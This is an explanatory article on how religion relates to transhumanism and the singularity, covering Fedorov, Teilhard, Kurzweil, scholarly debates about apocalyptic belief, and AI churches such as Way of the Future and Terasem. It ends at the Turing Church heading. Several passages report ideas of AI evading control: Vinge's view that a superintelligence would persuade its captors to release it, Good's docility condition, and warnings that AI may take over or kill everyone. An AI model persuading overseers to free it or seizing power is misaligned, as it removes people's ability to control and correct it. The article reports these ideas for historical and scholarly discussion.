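# Religion, transhumanism and the technological singularity: how Christians, Mormons, Buddhists and Muslims have responded

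## What are transhumanism and the singularity, and what religious ideas shaped them?

Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to overcome their biological limits, above all ageing, death and the limits of the mind. It grew into an organised movement in the late twentieth century, first around Los Angeles and then internationally. Many transhumanists also expect machines to surpass human intelligence, and some expect to live to see it. Most transhumanists are not religious, but religions promised endless life and transformed bodies long before computers existed, and several of the thinkers behind the movement were Christians or had read Christian writers. Believers have since joined the movement, reworked its ideas or condemned it, and a few see it as a sign that the End Times, the final events of history foretold in their scriptures, are approaching.

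### The terms

Metanexus' *Technology and Eschatology*, a paper comparing Christian and transhumanist ideas of human transformation, follows the sociologist James Hughes in defining transhumanism as the view that human beings "should use technology to transcend the limitations of the body and ...". Because the definition is about what people should do, a person who only predicts such changes, or dreads them, is not a transhumanist. The same paper quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who calls present human nature "a half-baked beginning" and hopes people will become "posthuman", meaning beings with vastly greater capacities than ours.

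Posthumanism, which is distinct from transhumanism, is a family of mostly academic views that deny humans a fixed or central place and blur the line between human, machine and environment. Transhumanists typically want more of what humanists have always prized, such as reason, choice and a long life, while posthumanists doubt that the human individual was ever so separate or special.

A superintelligence is an intelligence that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. A mind that is only faster than ours may not qualify. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at enormous speed for a thousand years, would ever have a human insight. He thought the more important kind of superhuman mind would differ from ours in quality as well as speed.

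The singularity is a predicted period when machine intelligence passes the human level and change becomes too fast or strange to foresee. Writers disagree about what is essential to it. Vinge thinks it is the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, without which we would merely get a glut of riches. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defines it as a time when technology changes so fast that it irreversibly transforms human life. A transhumanist writer coined the word "singularitarian" in 1991 for someone who believes in the singularity. It later came to mean someone who also thinks people should act to make the singularity go well. Many transhumanists are not singularitarians, since a person can want medicine to defeat ageing and have no opinion about AI.

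Mind uploading is the hypothetical copying of a person's mind from the brain to a computer. It differs from building an artificial intelligence because the uploaded mind would be copied from an existing person. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the copy would be the same person or only a close likeness, and the question is important to traditions that teach a soul or a bodily resurrection.

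### From Fedorov to Kurzweil

*A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) goes back to prehistoric burials, but the first person to turn the conquest of death into something like a research programme was probably Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Moscow librarian and ascetic Orthodox Christian. Tolstoy and Dostoevsky admired him, and he taught the young Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, later a pioneer of spaceflight theory. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nikolai Fedorovich Fedorov (1829—1903)*, he wanted humanity to unite and use science to physically resurrect everyone who has ever died, a programme he called "the common task".

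Fedorov reached this view through a moral argument. Nobody can replace a dead parent as one citizen replaces another, and remembering the dead is not the same as having them. He concluded that if we really love our forebears, we must want them back. Having children does not help, since each new generation only adds to the dead. Dobieszewski (2012), in *Nikolai Fyodorov*, explains that Fedorov fitted this to Christian teaching by distinguishing two Russian words that differ by one letter. *Voskresenie* is the resurrection that God brings about and believers await. *Voskreshenie* is the raising of the dead as a deed, which God accomplishes through human beings, and Fedorov took Christ's raising of Lazarus as its model. He even read the commandment not to kill as a command to raise the dead. He also hoped for weather control, solar energy, better medicine and space exploration.

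Fedorov did not think technology made God unnecessary. He wrote that if people refused the common task, God would still raise the dead, but only the elect would be saved and the rest would face eternal punishment. Cooperation was the way to save everybody. His harshest critics were nonetheless Christians, including the theologian Georges Florovsky, while some materialists treated him kindly. He is better seen as an early parallel to Western transhumanism than as its founder, since few people in the West knew his work. Advocates of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) took him up after the Cold War. One of the encyclopedia entry's two writers gives an address at Alcor, a cryonics organisation, which may explain some of the entry's warmth.

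The influence of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955) is much easier to trace. A French Jesuit priest and paleontologist, he wanted to show that evolution and Catholic faith describe the same process. He held that matter takes more complex forms over time and that consciousness grows with complexity. In *On The Probable Coming of an 'Ultra-Humanity'*, he treated the human being as matter so complex that deliberate purpose starts to outweigh chance. In his account, human thought then spreads around the planet as a layer of its own, the "noosphere", and draws together until it reaches the Omega Point, where minds unite with one another and with God. *Cabinet* magazine (2017) reports that the Catholic Church forbade him to publish his main book, *The Phenomenon of Man*, which appeared only in 1955. By 1949, according to Motherboard's *The Priest Who Believed in God and the Singularity*, he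 was describing the pursuit of this future as "transhumanizing".

The English biologist Julian Huxley, who knew Teilhard and wrote the introduction to the English edition of his book, popularized the word "transhumanism". Huxley's *Transhumanism* (1957, reprinted 2015) opens with the universe becoming conscious of itself in a few human beings. Huxley compares humanity to someone who has been appointed managing director of evolution and cannot refuse the job. He therefore wants a systematic exploration of human possibilities, including spiritual ones, and asks why people who can learn the technique of tennis could not also learn that of mystical ecstasy. He speaks of a "cosmic duty", partly to oneself and partly to others. Huxley was a eugenicist, and he also calls for a population policy that favours "quality of people, not mere quantity". He describes his outlook as a "new belief" and gives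 it a creed, "I believe in transhumanism".

It is hard to say how much of this came from Teilhard. The Christian Transhumanist Association's *Pierre Teilhard de Chardin* says Huxley explicitly set out to secularise the priest's ideas, but the association has an interest in finding Christian roots for transhumanism, and Huxley's essay does not mention Teilhard. The same page traces the noun to the Canadian philosopher W. D. Lighthall, who in 1940 wrote of the apostle Paul's "transhumanism" and of a phrase in Dante, so the word had religious associations before Huxley used it. Huxley was not a Christian, and even the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Julian Huxley*, a friendly portrait, acknowledges that he did not share the association's theology. But he kept the idea that the universe has a direction and that humanity has a calling within it.

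The singularity idea's focus on thinking machines, which Huxley's essay doesn't mention, comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who had broken German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined such a machine as one that far surpasses humans at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, the machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell us how to control it, a condition that later writers often drop.

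Good's argument needs no religious premise, but it assumes that improvements do not become so much harder with each round that the process stalls. He left this assumption mostly unexamined. He also thought someone would probably build the machine before 2000, which did not happen.

The documentary maker James Barrat reports in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that Good gave up belief in God after his sister died in a theatre fire. Good liked to joke that God sends more coincidences to those who doubt, so as to offer evidence without forcing anyone to believe. A friend told Barrat that Good eventually raised his probability for God's existence from zero to 0.1, because in the Bayesian statistics he practised, no evidence can raise a probability that starts at exactly zero. Good also became more pessimistic about the machines. His 1965 paper begins with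 the claim that human survival depends on building a superintelligent machine early. In a biographical note of 1998, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would prevent anyone from stopping. He added, in a grim allusion to Genesis, that man would probably construct the *deus ex machina* "in his own image".

The American physicist Frank Tipler brought the religious content back in full. He borrowed the term Omega Point from Teilhard and tried to derive such a point from cosmology. He supposed that the universe would one day stop expanding and collapse. By then intelligent life would have spread through all of it, and the energy of the collapse would allow unlimited computation before the end, enough to run a perfect simulation of every person who had ever lived. Tipler called this the resurrection of the dead. Fedorov had also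 sought to resurrect the dead, but by rebuilding their bodies. Tipler wrote that he had begun his career as a convinced atheist, but a later book, *The Physics of Christianity* (2007), defends Christian doctrines outright.

Few physicists followed Tipler. In *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković called *The Physics of Immortality* (1994) the most controversial item in his bibliography and found its religious reading of cosmology mostly "funny or absurd", though he also thought some of Tipler's critics unfair. The more serious problem is that Tipler's scheme needs a universe that recollapses. Unlike most accounts of the resurrection, it therefore made a claim that astronomers could check, and from 1998 surveys of distant supernovae pointed instead to a repulsive "dark energy" and an expansion that goes on for ever.

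Vinge gave the singularity its present meaning in a paper for a NASA symposium in 1993. The mathematician John von Neumann had already used the word in the 1950s for a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them, but he seems to have had ordinary technical progress in mind. Vinge tied it to superhuman intelligence and listed four ways it might arise: computers might "wake up", large networks might do so along with their users, people might merge closely with their machines, or biologists might improve the brain. He doubted that anyone could prevent it, because each step would give an advantage to whoever took it first. He also doubted that a superhuman intelligence could be confined, because one that thought a million times faster than its captors would eventually persuade them to let it out.

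Vinge professed no faith in the essay, and his tone is more worried than devout, but he repeatedly encountered religious questions. In the best case he imagined, humans become their own successors and live as long as the universe does. He thought a mind that lived that long without growing would resemble a repeating tape after a few thousand years, but that if it grew without limit, it might feel little kinship with the person it once was. He closed by agreeing with the physicist Freeman Dyson that God is what mind becomes when it has grown beyond our comprehension.

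By then there was a transhumanist movement. The philosopher Max More had published a set of transhumanist principles in 1990, and in 1998 Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. Kurzweil brought the singularity to a mass audience. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) put the event at about 2045, based on long-run exponential growth in computing. Kurzweil, who was raised Unitarian by secular Jewish parents, also described the future in theological terms. He predicted that intelligence would spread until it saturated the matter and energy of the universe, which would then "wake up", and he said this was about as close to God as he could imagine. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) kept the date of 2045, along with his older forecast of human-level AI by 2029.

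*Cabinet* finds an almost exact overlap between the futures that Kurzweil and Teilhard describe. The outlines do match, but Teilhard's Omega is the God who already exists and draws evolution towards himself, while Kurzweil's godlike universe does not exist until intelligence makes it. Whether such similarities make transhumanism a religion is a separate question.

### The religious terms

Eschatology is teaching about the final destiny of people and the world, including death, judgement and the life to come. It need not treat the end as near. Augustine (354–430), the most influential theologian of Western Christianity, believed that history runs once, in one direction, from God and back to God, and he could believe this without expecting to see the end himself.

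Apocalyptic thinking adds urgency. Apocalyptic thinkers believe the present age is corrupt and will soon end in a sudden break that brings in a transformed world. Christian dispensationalism, with its timetable of rapture and Antichrist, is a modern example.

Theosis, or divinisation, is the Christian teaching that humans are called to share in the life of God. Its classic formula, that God became man so that man might become God, goes back to Irenaeus of Lyon in the second century. According to Metanexus, Irenaeus meant that humans shed ignorance, immorality and mortality without turning into the creator, and that each person remains distinct from God and from everyone else. The process begins and ends with God, so nobody can carry it out alone. Eastern Christians made theosis the centre of their account of salvation, while Western Christians have been warier of the language and speak more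 of forgiveness and moral renewal.

The image of God is the teaching, from the first chapter of Genesis, that God made humans in his likeness. Many accounts of human dignity rest on it, but theologians have never agreed on what the likeness is. Irenaeus found it in the human species as a whole, which begins immature and reaches completion only in Christ. Gregory of Nyssa, in the fourth century, argued that because God is beyond knowing, human nature must be a mystery too. He read the "garments of skin" that God gives Adam and Eve after their disobedience as an allegory of mortal life. Early theologians who shared this view counted farming, the arts and the sciences among the garments, as gifts to make a harder life bearable. On that reading, technology has a place in God's plan as a remedy for the fallen condition, but not as a means of escaping it.

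### Superintelligence in late 2026

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. As of December 2026, about four years of that window remain, and Kurzweil's date for human-level AI is even sooner. Such dates prove little on their own, and Vinge himself passed on a friend's complaint that enthusiasts had been promising such machines within thirty years for the past thirty years. But forecasts now come from the AI industry as well as from novelists and futurists. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. He called the use of AI to speed up AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", an early form of the mechanism Good described in 1965.

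## Is belief in the singularity a form of religion?

People who call belief in the singularity a religion can mean at least three things. They may mean that it descends from religion, so that a culture without Christianity would never have come up with it. They may mean that it has the same structure as some religious beliefs, for example that an intolerable world will soon give way to a perfect one. Or they may mean that it serves the same purposes for believers, consoling them about death and helping them decide what is worth doing. Any of these could be true without the others. European universities descend largely from the medieval Church, but teaching physics in them is not a religious practice. Football clubs give their supporters ritual and company, as religions do, without sharing religious beliefs about the end of the world.

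The phrase "rapture of the nerds" combines all three claims. In popular American evangelical belief, the rapture is the moment when Christ takes believers up from the earth and leaves everyone else behind. The joke was circulating in science fiction by the late 1990s and is often credited to the Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod. Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross used it as the title of a comic novel in 2012. A glossary of the Extropians, an early transhumanist group, similarly defines the singularity as "The Techno-Rapture". The scholar of religion Oliver Krüger (2021) takes the epigraph of *"The Singularity is near!" Visions of Artificial Intelligence in Posthumanism and Transhumanism* from that glossary.

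### What counts as a religion?

Substantive definitions identify religion by what people believe in, usually gods or other supernatural beings. By that standard Kurzweil's belief is not religious, because everything in the future he predicts is made of ordinary matter and obeys physics. Functional definitions identify religion by what a belief or practice does for people. The theologian Paul Tillich described faith as "ultimate concern", meaning whatever a person takes with unconditional seriousness. Sociologists who follow Émile Durkheim look for practices that bind a community around something sacred. Someone who arranges their whole life around surviving until 2045 probably has a faith in Tillich's sense, but if they do it alone, they don't have a religion in Durkheim's.

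Scholars who find religion in transhumanism mostly use functional definitions of religion. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Robert Geraci (2010) adopts one from the historian David Chidester, who defines religion as the negotiation of what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. Transhumanism easily meets this definition, which is close to a description of its subject matter. Geraci also borrows Chidester's term "authentic fake" for practices that are fraudulent but still serve real religious functions, such as building communities and giving a sense of transcendence. But Chidester has also applied his ideas to Coca-Cola, baseball and rock and roll. A definition that broad can show that transhumanists care about large questions, but not that they are more like members of a conventional religion than baseball fans are.

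In *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith* (2012), the historian of Judaism Hava Tirosh-Samuelson calls transhumanism a hybrid because it turns religious hopes such as immortality into engineering goals and also treats technology as a means of salvation. She considers people who want to enhance themselves now, with drugs, implants or genetic changes, to be straightforwardly secular. But she finds many religious themes among those who look forward to uploading and the singularity. They have authoritative texts, a charismatic leader in Kurzweil, a moral vision and a story about where history is going. She cites Amarnath Amarasingam, who classifies futurology as a new religious movement on similar grounds, and the philosopher Patrick Hopkins, who makes the milder suggestion that transhumanism might be "religious, if not a religion".

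Tirosh-Samuelson concludes that transhumanism functions as a religion "by all measures", which seems too strong given her own evidence. She lists ritual, prayer and communication with gods among the characteristics of religion. Transhumanists as a group do not pray, and she expects them to develop rituals "eventually", which suggests that they had few in 2012. The phrase "secularist faith", from her title, fits her findings better than "religion" does.

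Some transhumanists want their movement to be called a religion. According to Tirosh-Samuelson, Gregory Jordan urged his fellow transhumanists in 2006 to define it as one, though without dogma. Jordan pointed out that transhumanists expect "godlike" beings, which would be supernatural in the sense of having the greatest powers that nature allows. If we accept that sense of "supernatural", Kurzweil's beliefs also pass the substantive test, so much of the dispute is about how words are defined.

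The role that belief in the singularity plays in believers' lives is a factual question, but these scholars mostly studied books by a few leading writers, so we know much less about the readers. Someone who expects human-level AI by 2029 because of a graph may find no more consolation in that prediction than in a forecast of recession. Groups that hold services or call themselves churches are clearer cases of religion, but a person can expect a singularity without joining one.

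The philosopher Mikolaj Sławkowski-Rode (2024), in *Transhumanism, Immortality, and Transcendence*, denies that an endless life could replace religious hope. He argues that death threatens the objectivity of the meanings and values around which people organise their lives, and that transhumanists misunderstand this threat. On his account, religious believers hope for something that even infinitely many years would not provide. This is a good reason to think uploading would be a poor substitute for heaven, but a weaker reason to think nobody uses it as one, since people can take comfort in a promise he finds inadequate.

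### Apocalyptic AI

Geraci's best-known argument, made first in a journal article, *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008), and then in a book, is that popular science follows the same pattern as ancient apocalyptic texts. In texts such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation, God will soon defeat the evil that makes good people suffer and set up a purified kingdom, where the saved will live in glorified bodies. Geraci finds this pattern above all in Kurzweil and in the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose *Mind Children* (1988) described how a robot surgeon might copy a brain into a computer layer by layer.

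1. Moravec and Kurzweil divide the world in two. The ancient writers opposed good to evil, and Geraci thinks the modern ones oppose mind to body.
2. They feel alienated, because they are stuck with the inferior half. Brains learn slowly, forget quickly and then die. Moravec calls the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of personal death.
3. They expect a rupture soon, and they think it is inevitable. Evolution, in the form of exponential growth in computing, provides the guarantee that God provided in the ancient texts.
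4. They expect new bodies in a new world. Minds will move into machines and later into cyberspace, where virtual bodies will do. The dead will return as simulations, which Moravec and Kurzweil count as the same people because they identify a person with a pattern in the brain and not with a particular body.

The last two steps fit both writers closely, but the first is much more doubtful. In *Gnosis in Cyberspace?*, Krüger, writing as Krueger (2005), had already disputed a similar claim by media theorists, who saw uploading as a revival of Gnosticism, a group of ancient movements that regarded the material world as evil and the body as a prison. He found no such contempt for the body in Moravec, Kurzweil or the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. They consider the body obsolete, as vinyl records became when compact discs arrived, but not evil. They measure progress by how much information a system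 can process. They also don't want to give up bodily pleasures, since Moravec's virtual future includes "incredible sex".

Geraci could reply that the structure is the same even though the content has changed, because a valuable part of us still needs to get free of an inferior part. But that description is so general that it would also count someone waiting for a hip replacement as a dualist. The writers he groups together also differ more than a single label suggests. As he acknowledges, the engineer Kevin Warwick expects people to keep their bodies and add computers to their brains, and the AI writer David Levy does not say precisely what will happen to us.

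Geraci also collected evidence that these ideas had spread. In his survey of robot hobbyists, 30 percent had read at least one Apocalyptic AI book. A US congressional committee discussed the singularity in a 2007 report on nanotechnology. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places in the first graduate programme at Singularity University, the California school built around Kurzweil's ideas. This shows that the ideas were popular, but not that people believed them or that any such belief was religious. Many people at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, told Geraci that they had never discussed the claims before he asked. Most contributors to a 2008 special report on the singularity in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* were sceptical.

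### The singularity and the rapture

In *The Singularity and the Rapture* (2012), the theologian Ronald Cole-Turner compares Kurzweil with modern evangelical bestsellers rather than ancient texts. He finds the closest match in Hal Lindsey's *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970, with Carole Carlson), which treats the Bible as a timetable. Lindsey's sequence begins with the founding of Israel in 1948 and continues through the rapture, seven years of tribulation, the return of Christ and a thousand years of peace. Christ then takes apart the atoms of the galaxy and reassembles them as a new heaven and earth. Kurzweil describes six epochs, from the origin of matter to a universe saturated with intelligence. Cole-Turner finds that both men expect the great changes to come within a generation, in distinct stages that we can know in advance.

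He even finds a counterpart to the rapture. Kurzweil discusses the futurist John Smart's speculation that advanced civilisations might create a new universe and leave this one. But the joke about nerds is still wrong, because Lindsey's rapture comes early and rescues a minority from disaster, while Kurzweil's departure, if it happens at all, comes after the singularity and isn't reserved for people who believed in him. Kurzweil's singularity has more in common with Lindsey's new creation than with the rapture.

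According to Cole-Turner, the main difference between Lindsey and Kurzweil is the role they give humans. Lindsey thinks humans have almost no influence on events and that their technology makes matters worse, while Kurzweil thinks they build the machines that bring the change about. Cole-Turner warns against making too much of this difference, because in Kurzweil's account the machines take over once they surpass us, and the human role shrinks. Lindsey also differs from Kurzweil, as Teilhard does, in believing that God already exists.

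Other evangelicals are much less like Kurzweil. Rick Warren, whose *The Purpose Driven Life* sold over 30 million copies, calls it "futile" to speculate about exactly when Christ will return, and tells readers that they will never become gods. So the resemblance holds only for Christians who put dates on the end times. Lindsey thought the events he predicted could all happen within forty years or so of 1948, or by about 1988. Cole-Turner observes that when such dates pass, believers tend to revise the prediction and keep the faith, as the first Christians did when the general resurrection did not happen. He leaves open whether singularity believers will have to do the same.

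### Where the idea came from

Geraci thinks that belief in transcendent machines and uploading results from the apocalyptic ideas that pervade Western culture. Krüger's history includes more influences and gives a large part to the Enlightenment, when French writers such as Fontenelle and the Abbé de Saint-Pierre developed a general doctrine of progress and others added that progress would speed up. The historian Edward Gibbon described it as slow at first and then "increasing by degrees with redoubled velocity". Krüger notes that belief in accelerating progress motivated people in the eighteenth century, as it does now, because they could expect the benefits within their own lifetimes and could count on a share if they committed themselves fully.

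Krüger also points to the American frontier. After settlers had occupied the West, Americans looked for frontiers elsewhere, and in 1945 the presidential adviser Vannevar Bush described science as one in his report *Science, the Endless Frontier*. In this view, the singularity is another frontier, which humans cannot see past but their machines will cross on the way to the stars. Krüger acknowledges the Christian contribution too. He discusses Teilhard's influence and cites the historian Ernst Benz, who thought the expectation of ever faster change was characteristic of Christian ideas of salvation. If Benz is right, some of the secular sources of belief in the singularity had Christian origins.

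Krüger also pays more attention than Geraci to where the comparison fails. The Book of Revelation describes the New Jerusalem in great detail, whereas Vinge and Kurzweil say we cannot see past the singularity (though Kurzweil then describes much of what follows it). Christian and Jewish salvation depends on God's judgement of how people have behaved, but the singularity would make immortality available to everybody. Krüger advises against relying on Kurzweil's Unitarian upbringing to explain this difference. Unitarian Universalists do teach universal salvation, but other singularity writers reached the same conclusion without that background.

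The sociologist and transhumanist James Hughes, in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, instead regards transhumanism as a modern expression of ancient wishes found in many cultures, which people before the Enlightenment could express only through religion, magical medicine and spiritual practice. On this view, religion and transhumanism share an origin, rather than one descending from the other. This seems right about the wish for immortality, which Chinese alchemists pursued without biblical influence. It is less convincing about the expectation of a single, imminent break in history foretold by signs. That idea is much more specific, and it quite plausibly descends from Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought.

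In *Transhumanism: A Religion Without Religion* (2024), Michael Sherbert defends the strongest version of the descent claim. Following the philosopher Jacques Derrida, he holds that a secularised religious concept remains religious, so he treats transhumanism as Christian ideology surviving in scientific form. But Sherbert, again with Derrida, finds the same inheritance in democracy, sovereignty, tolerance and freedom, so his argument doesn't show that transhumanism is more religious than they are.

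### Two test cases

Most of these comparisons rely on Kurzweil, who is the easiest case. The other prominent kind of singularity belief is that superintelligent AI may kill everyone, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Geraci's features, with some of Krüger's, fit Kurzweil's view and this warning very differently.

| Feature of apocalyptic belief | Kurzweil's forecasts | Warnings of extinction by AI |
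|---|---|---|
| A world divided in two | Partly: mind matters more than body, but the body is not evil | Poor fit: the machine need not be evil, only indifferent to us |
| Alienation from the present | Fits: ageing and forgetting are intolerable | Poor fit: the present world is what people want to save |
| A rupture coming soon | Fits: 2045 | Often fits, though many people give probabilities instead of dates |
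| New bodies in a new world | Fits: uploads and virtual bodies | Fails: nobody survives |
| A guaranteed outcome | Fits: a law of accelerating returns | Usually fails: people can still stop it |
| Judgement according to conduct | Fails: immortality is open to all | Fails: the innocent die too |

The extinction warning resembles the Bible's conditional warnings more than its apocalypse, because it lacks the part of the apocalypse that believers look forward to. Jonah tells the people of Nineveh that God will destroy their city, they repent, and God spares it. Someone who warns of extinction likewise hopes that people will listen and prevent it. But this form isn't distinctively religious either, since doctors and climate scientists also use it.

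The comparison is stronger when one person holds both the hope and the fear. Krüger quotes the young Yudkowsky, who in 1999 described the singularity as a chance of "winning the Grand Prize, the true Utopia", with endless growth for every human being, and soon afterwards said he was working to "save everyone". If the only possible outcomes are paradise and annihilation, and which one we get depends on what a few people do in the next few years, the belief does look like belief in heaven and hell. But a person can accept the warning without expecting the paradise, as Vinge largely did. Cole-Turner calls Vinge the most obvious secular counterpart to Lindsey and considers Kurzweil closer to the more hopeful evangelicals.

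### Recent critics and the replies

The comparison has moved from academic journals into arguments about the AI industry. Ruby Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, describes a "techno-utopian dream" in which technology mends a broken world, extends the life of the body and frees the mind from matter, a sequence for which Thelot cites Geraci. According to a report in the National Catholic Reporter, people in Silicon Valley use increasingly religious language about AI, both when they fear that it will destroy humanity and when they hope to merge with it. One of the sceptics it names, Dylan Baker, a former Google employee now at the Distributed AI Research Institute, doubts that the technology deserves such fear.

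According to Religion News Service, the science writer Adam Becker thinks that people who predict doom from AI and people who predict salvation serve the same ends, because both present AI as all-powerful. He includes Yudkowsky and Soares, although they want governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Becker is partly right, because a company may well gain from the impression that its product could end the world. But a warning can be correct even if companies profit from it, and the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want would cost those companies money.

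Believers in the singularity have long answered the charge that their belief is a religion. Yudkowsky, an atheist, asked readers of his 1999 principles for singularitarians to keep the singularity sharply apart from religious ideas. Kurzweil responds in *The Singularity Is Near* to the writer George Gilder, who had called his views a substitute for lost faith. Kurzweil grants the apparent similarities but says he was not looking for a replacement for religion. He says he began tracking technology trends to time his own inventions, and his conclusions followed from that. His reply would be more persuasive if he did not also, as Geraci points out, call the project a "spiritual quest" and write of the need for a new religion. But it is the right kind of reply, because it gives a reason for the belief that has nothing to do with Revelation.

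### Does the resemblance count against the belief?

Many people who make the comparison want us to draw a conclusion from it, roughly that this is just the apocalypse again and we should disbelieve it. Set out in full, the argument goes something like this:

1. People expect superintelligence to save or destroy the world because they have inherited the pattern of apocalyptic religion, or because they feel the needs that produced it.
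2. People who follow that pattern predict an imminent end whether or not one is coming.
3. If someone would have held a belief whether or not it was true, they have no good reason to hold it.
4. So we should disbelieve predictions of superintelligence.

Most of the scholars whose work supports the first premise do not draw the conclusion. Geraci wants the religious content of popular science brought into the open "regardless of whether those theologies make accurate predictions", and Sherbert explicitly sets aside whether the predictions are feasible.

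They are wise to do so, because the conclusion does not follow. At most, the premises show that some people lack good reasons for their belief, and a belief held for bad reasons can still be true. Johannes Kepler found his third law of planetary motion while looking for God's harmonies in the heavens, and astronomers still use it. The first premise also leaves out other reasons people have. Someone who had never heard of the Bible could read Good's argument for an intelligence explosion and find it convincing. To answer that person, a critic has to show that the explosion would stall or that nobody can build the machine that starts it. Anna Sarosiek takes this approach in a review of Kurzweil, where she objects that he overlooks technological and biological constraints. Her objection, if correct, applies wherever he got the idea.

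The idea's ancestry becomes relevant when we cannot judge the argument ourselves and have to rely on the forecaster. It is then reasonable to ask whether different evidence would have changed the forecast. Krüger collects some discouraging findings. In 1993 Pattie Maes of MIT reported that almost all the futurists she had looked at expected technology to deliver immortality within their own lifetimes, when they would be about 70. Bostrom has remarked that AI forecasts tend to stay about twenty years away, near enough to attract attention but far enough to allow for breakthroughs that nobody can yet describe. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 257 AI predictions and found a similar cluster 15 to 20 years ahead, with experts' estimates varying as widely as those of non-experts. But they did not find Maes's pattern when they looked for it in AI forecasts.

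Individual forecasters' predictions give mixed evidence of wishful thinking. Krüger observes that Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that humans and machines would merge by 2099, and in 2005 that the singularity would come in 2045, when he would be 97. A 2009 documentary shows him taking 150 pills a day to live that long. This looks like wishful thinking, but he has kept to 2045 ever since, rather than postponing the date in the way Bostrom describes. Moravec and Minsky became more cautious as they aged, and later estimated that superhuman AI would arrive no earlier than 2050, when Minsky would have been 123. People who needed to believe that they would be saved would probably not have chosen that date.

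Sceptics can be biased too. Most of the contributors to the *IEEE Spectrum* report accepted that a computer could in principle equal the brain, but almost all of them thought it was centuries away at the earliest, an estimate that looks far too long in 2026. Some people may have put the date far off partly because an early one sounded like religion.

A more careful version of the debunking argument relies on the record of past predictions rather than on psychology. People have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong, so we should start out doubting the next prediction. This is a fair starting point, but it depends on which predictions we count. Predictions that a new technology would be enormously powerful have a better record. H. G. Wells, for example, wrote about atomic bombs in 1914. Counting predictions of extinction has a further flaw, because nobody will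 ever be able to record a correct one. The record would therefore look the same to us whether the risk had been tiny or considerable.

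## Which groups worship AI or treat technology as a path to salvation?

A few tiny groups that belong to no older tradition have registered as churches or call their beliefs a faith. Of the four best known, only Way of the Future set out to worship an AI. Terasem, the Turing Church and the Church of Perpetual Life mainly hope that technology will defeat death, though the first two also expect it to produce a god.

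### Way of the Future

Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had co-founded Google's self-driving car programme, registered Way of the Future in California in 2015. Its stated purpose was to "develop and promote the realization of a Godhead based on artificial intelligence" (filings quoted in Valentino 2024, *The Churches of Artificial Intelligence*). Levandowski expected machines to take over from humans and wanted the handover to be peaceful. He didn't think the new god would throw lightning, but he told *WIRED* in 2017 that he knew no word other than "god" for something a billion times smarter than the smartest human. He hinted that the machines might treat us as pets or livestock, depending on how we had treated them.

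The church did almost nothing. At the start of 2017 it had no building, liturgy or website, and its tax records show no activities, money or expenses up to then. In May of that year Uber, its founder's new employer, threatened to fire him unless he cooperated in a lawsuit over secrets he had taken from Google. The next day he drafted the church's bylaws, which made him leader until he resigned or died, and he then went to the press. He had registered the church two years earlier, so he can't have invented it to deal with the lawsuit, though the timing of the bylaws and publicity looks suspicious. The anthropologist Webb Keane told Valentino that outsiders can only speculate about whether the founder was sincere.

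Levandowski later pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets, and Donald Trump pardoned him in January 2021. According to Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* (2021), the church had formally dissolved at the end of 2020. It gave its $175,172 in funds to the legal defence fund of the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation.

In late 2023 he announced that the church was back. CathNews' *Former Google engineer’s AI church* (2023) quotes him saying that engineers were now creating things that can "see everything, be everywhere, know everything". A year later, Valentino looked for the new congregation online and found only a Reddit group, which may be sincere or a joke and may have no connection with Levandowski. The group posted weekly prayers, including one from the Infinite Backrooms, an online archive of conversations between AI models. The moderator declined an interview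 because "it" had advised against speaking to the press, and said that "it" was not a press team.

### Terasem

Martine Rothblatt, who founded the satellite radio company Sirius and later went into biotechnology, started Terasem with her wife Bina. The name means "earth seed", and the inspiration was Octavia Butler's *Parable* novels, in which a young woman founds a religion that sends its followers to the stars. Terasem's four core beliefs are that life is purposeful, death is optional, God is technological and love is essential.

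The second belief depends on "mindfiles", digital records of a person's thoughts, memories, feelings and opinions. Rothblatt expects future software, which she calls mindware, to turn a mindfile into a "mindclone" that thinks as the person did. This would be much easier technically than mind uploading because nobody has to scan a brain, but a mindfile holds only what the person recorded, so the rest of the mindclone would be guesswork. According to New Times Broward-Palm Beach's *Terasem*, members save videos and Facebook profiles, bank their DNA by gargling mouthwash and posting the sample, and can have their mindfiles beamed into space from an antenna in Florida.

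According to Live Forever Club's *Terasem Movement Foundation (TMF)*, the foundation that stores these files dates from 2004. It absorbed a sister charity in 2021 and is based in Vermont. A separate body, the Terasem Movement Transreligion, runs the religious side. The Italian writer Giulio Prisco explains in Turing Church's *Terasem* that "joiners" meet on Zoom on the tenth of each month. The movement also holds public talks, where Frank Tipler has spoken about his Omega Point. Terasem's scriptures cite Tipler to support the hope that even people who left no mindfile may live again.

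### The Turing Church

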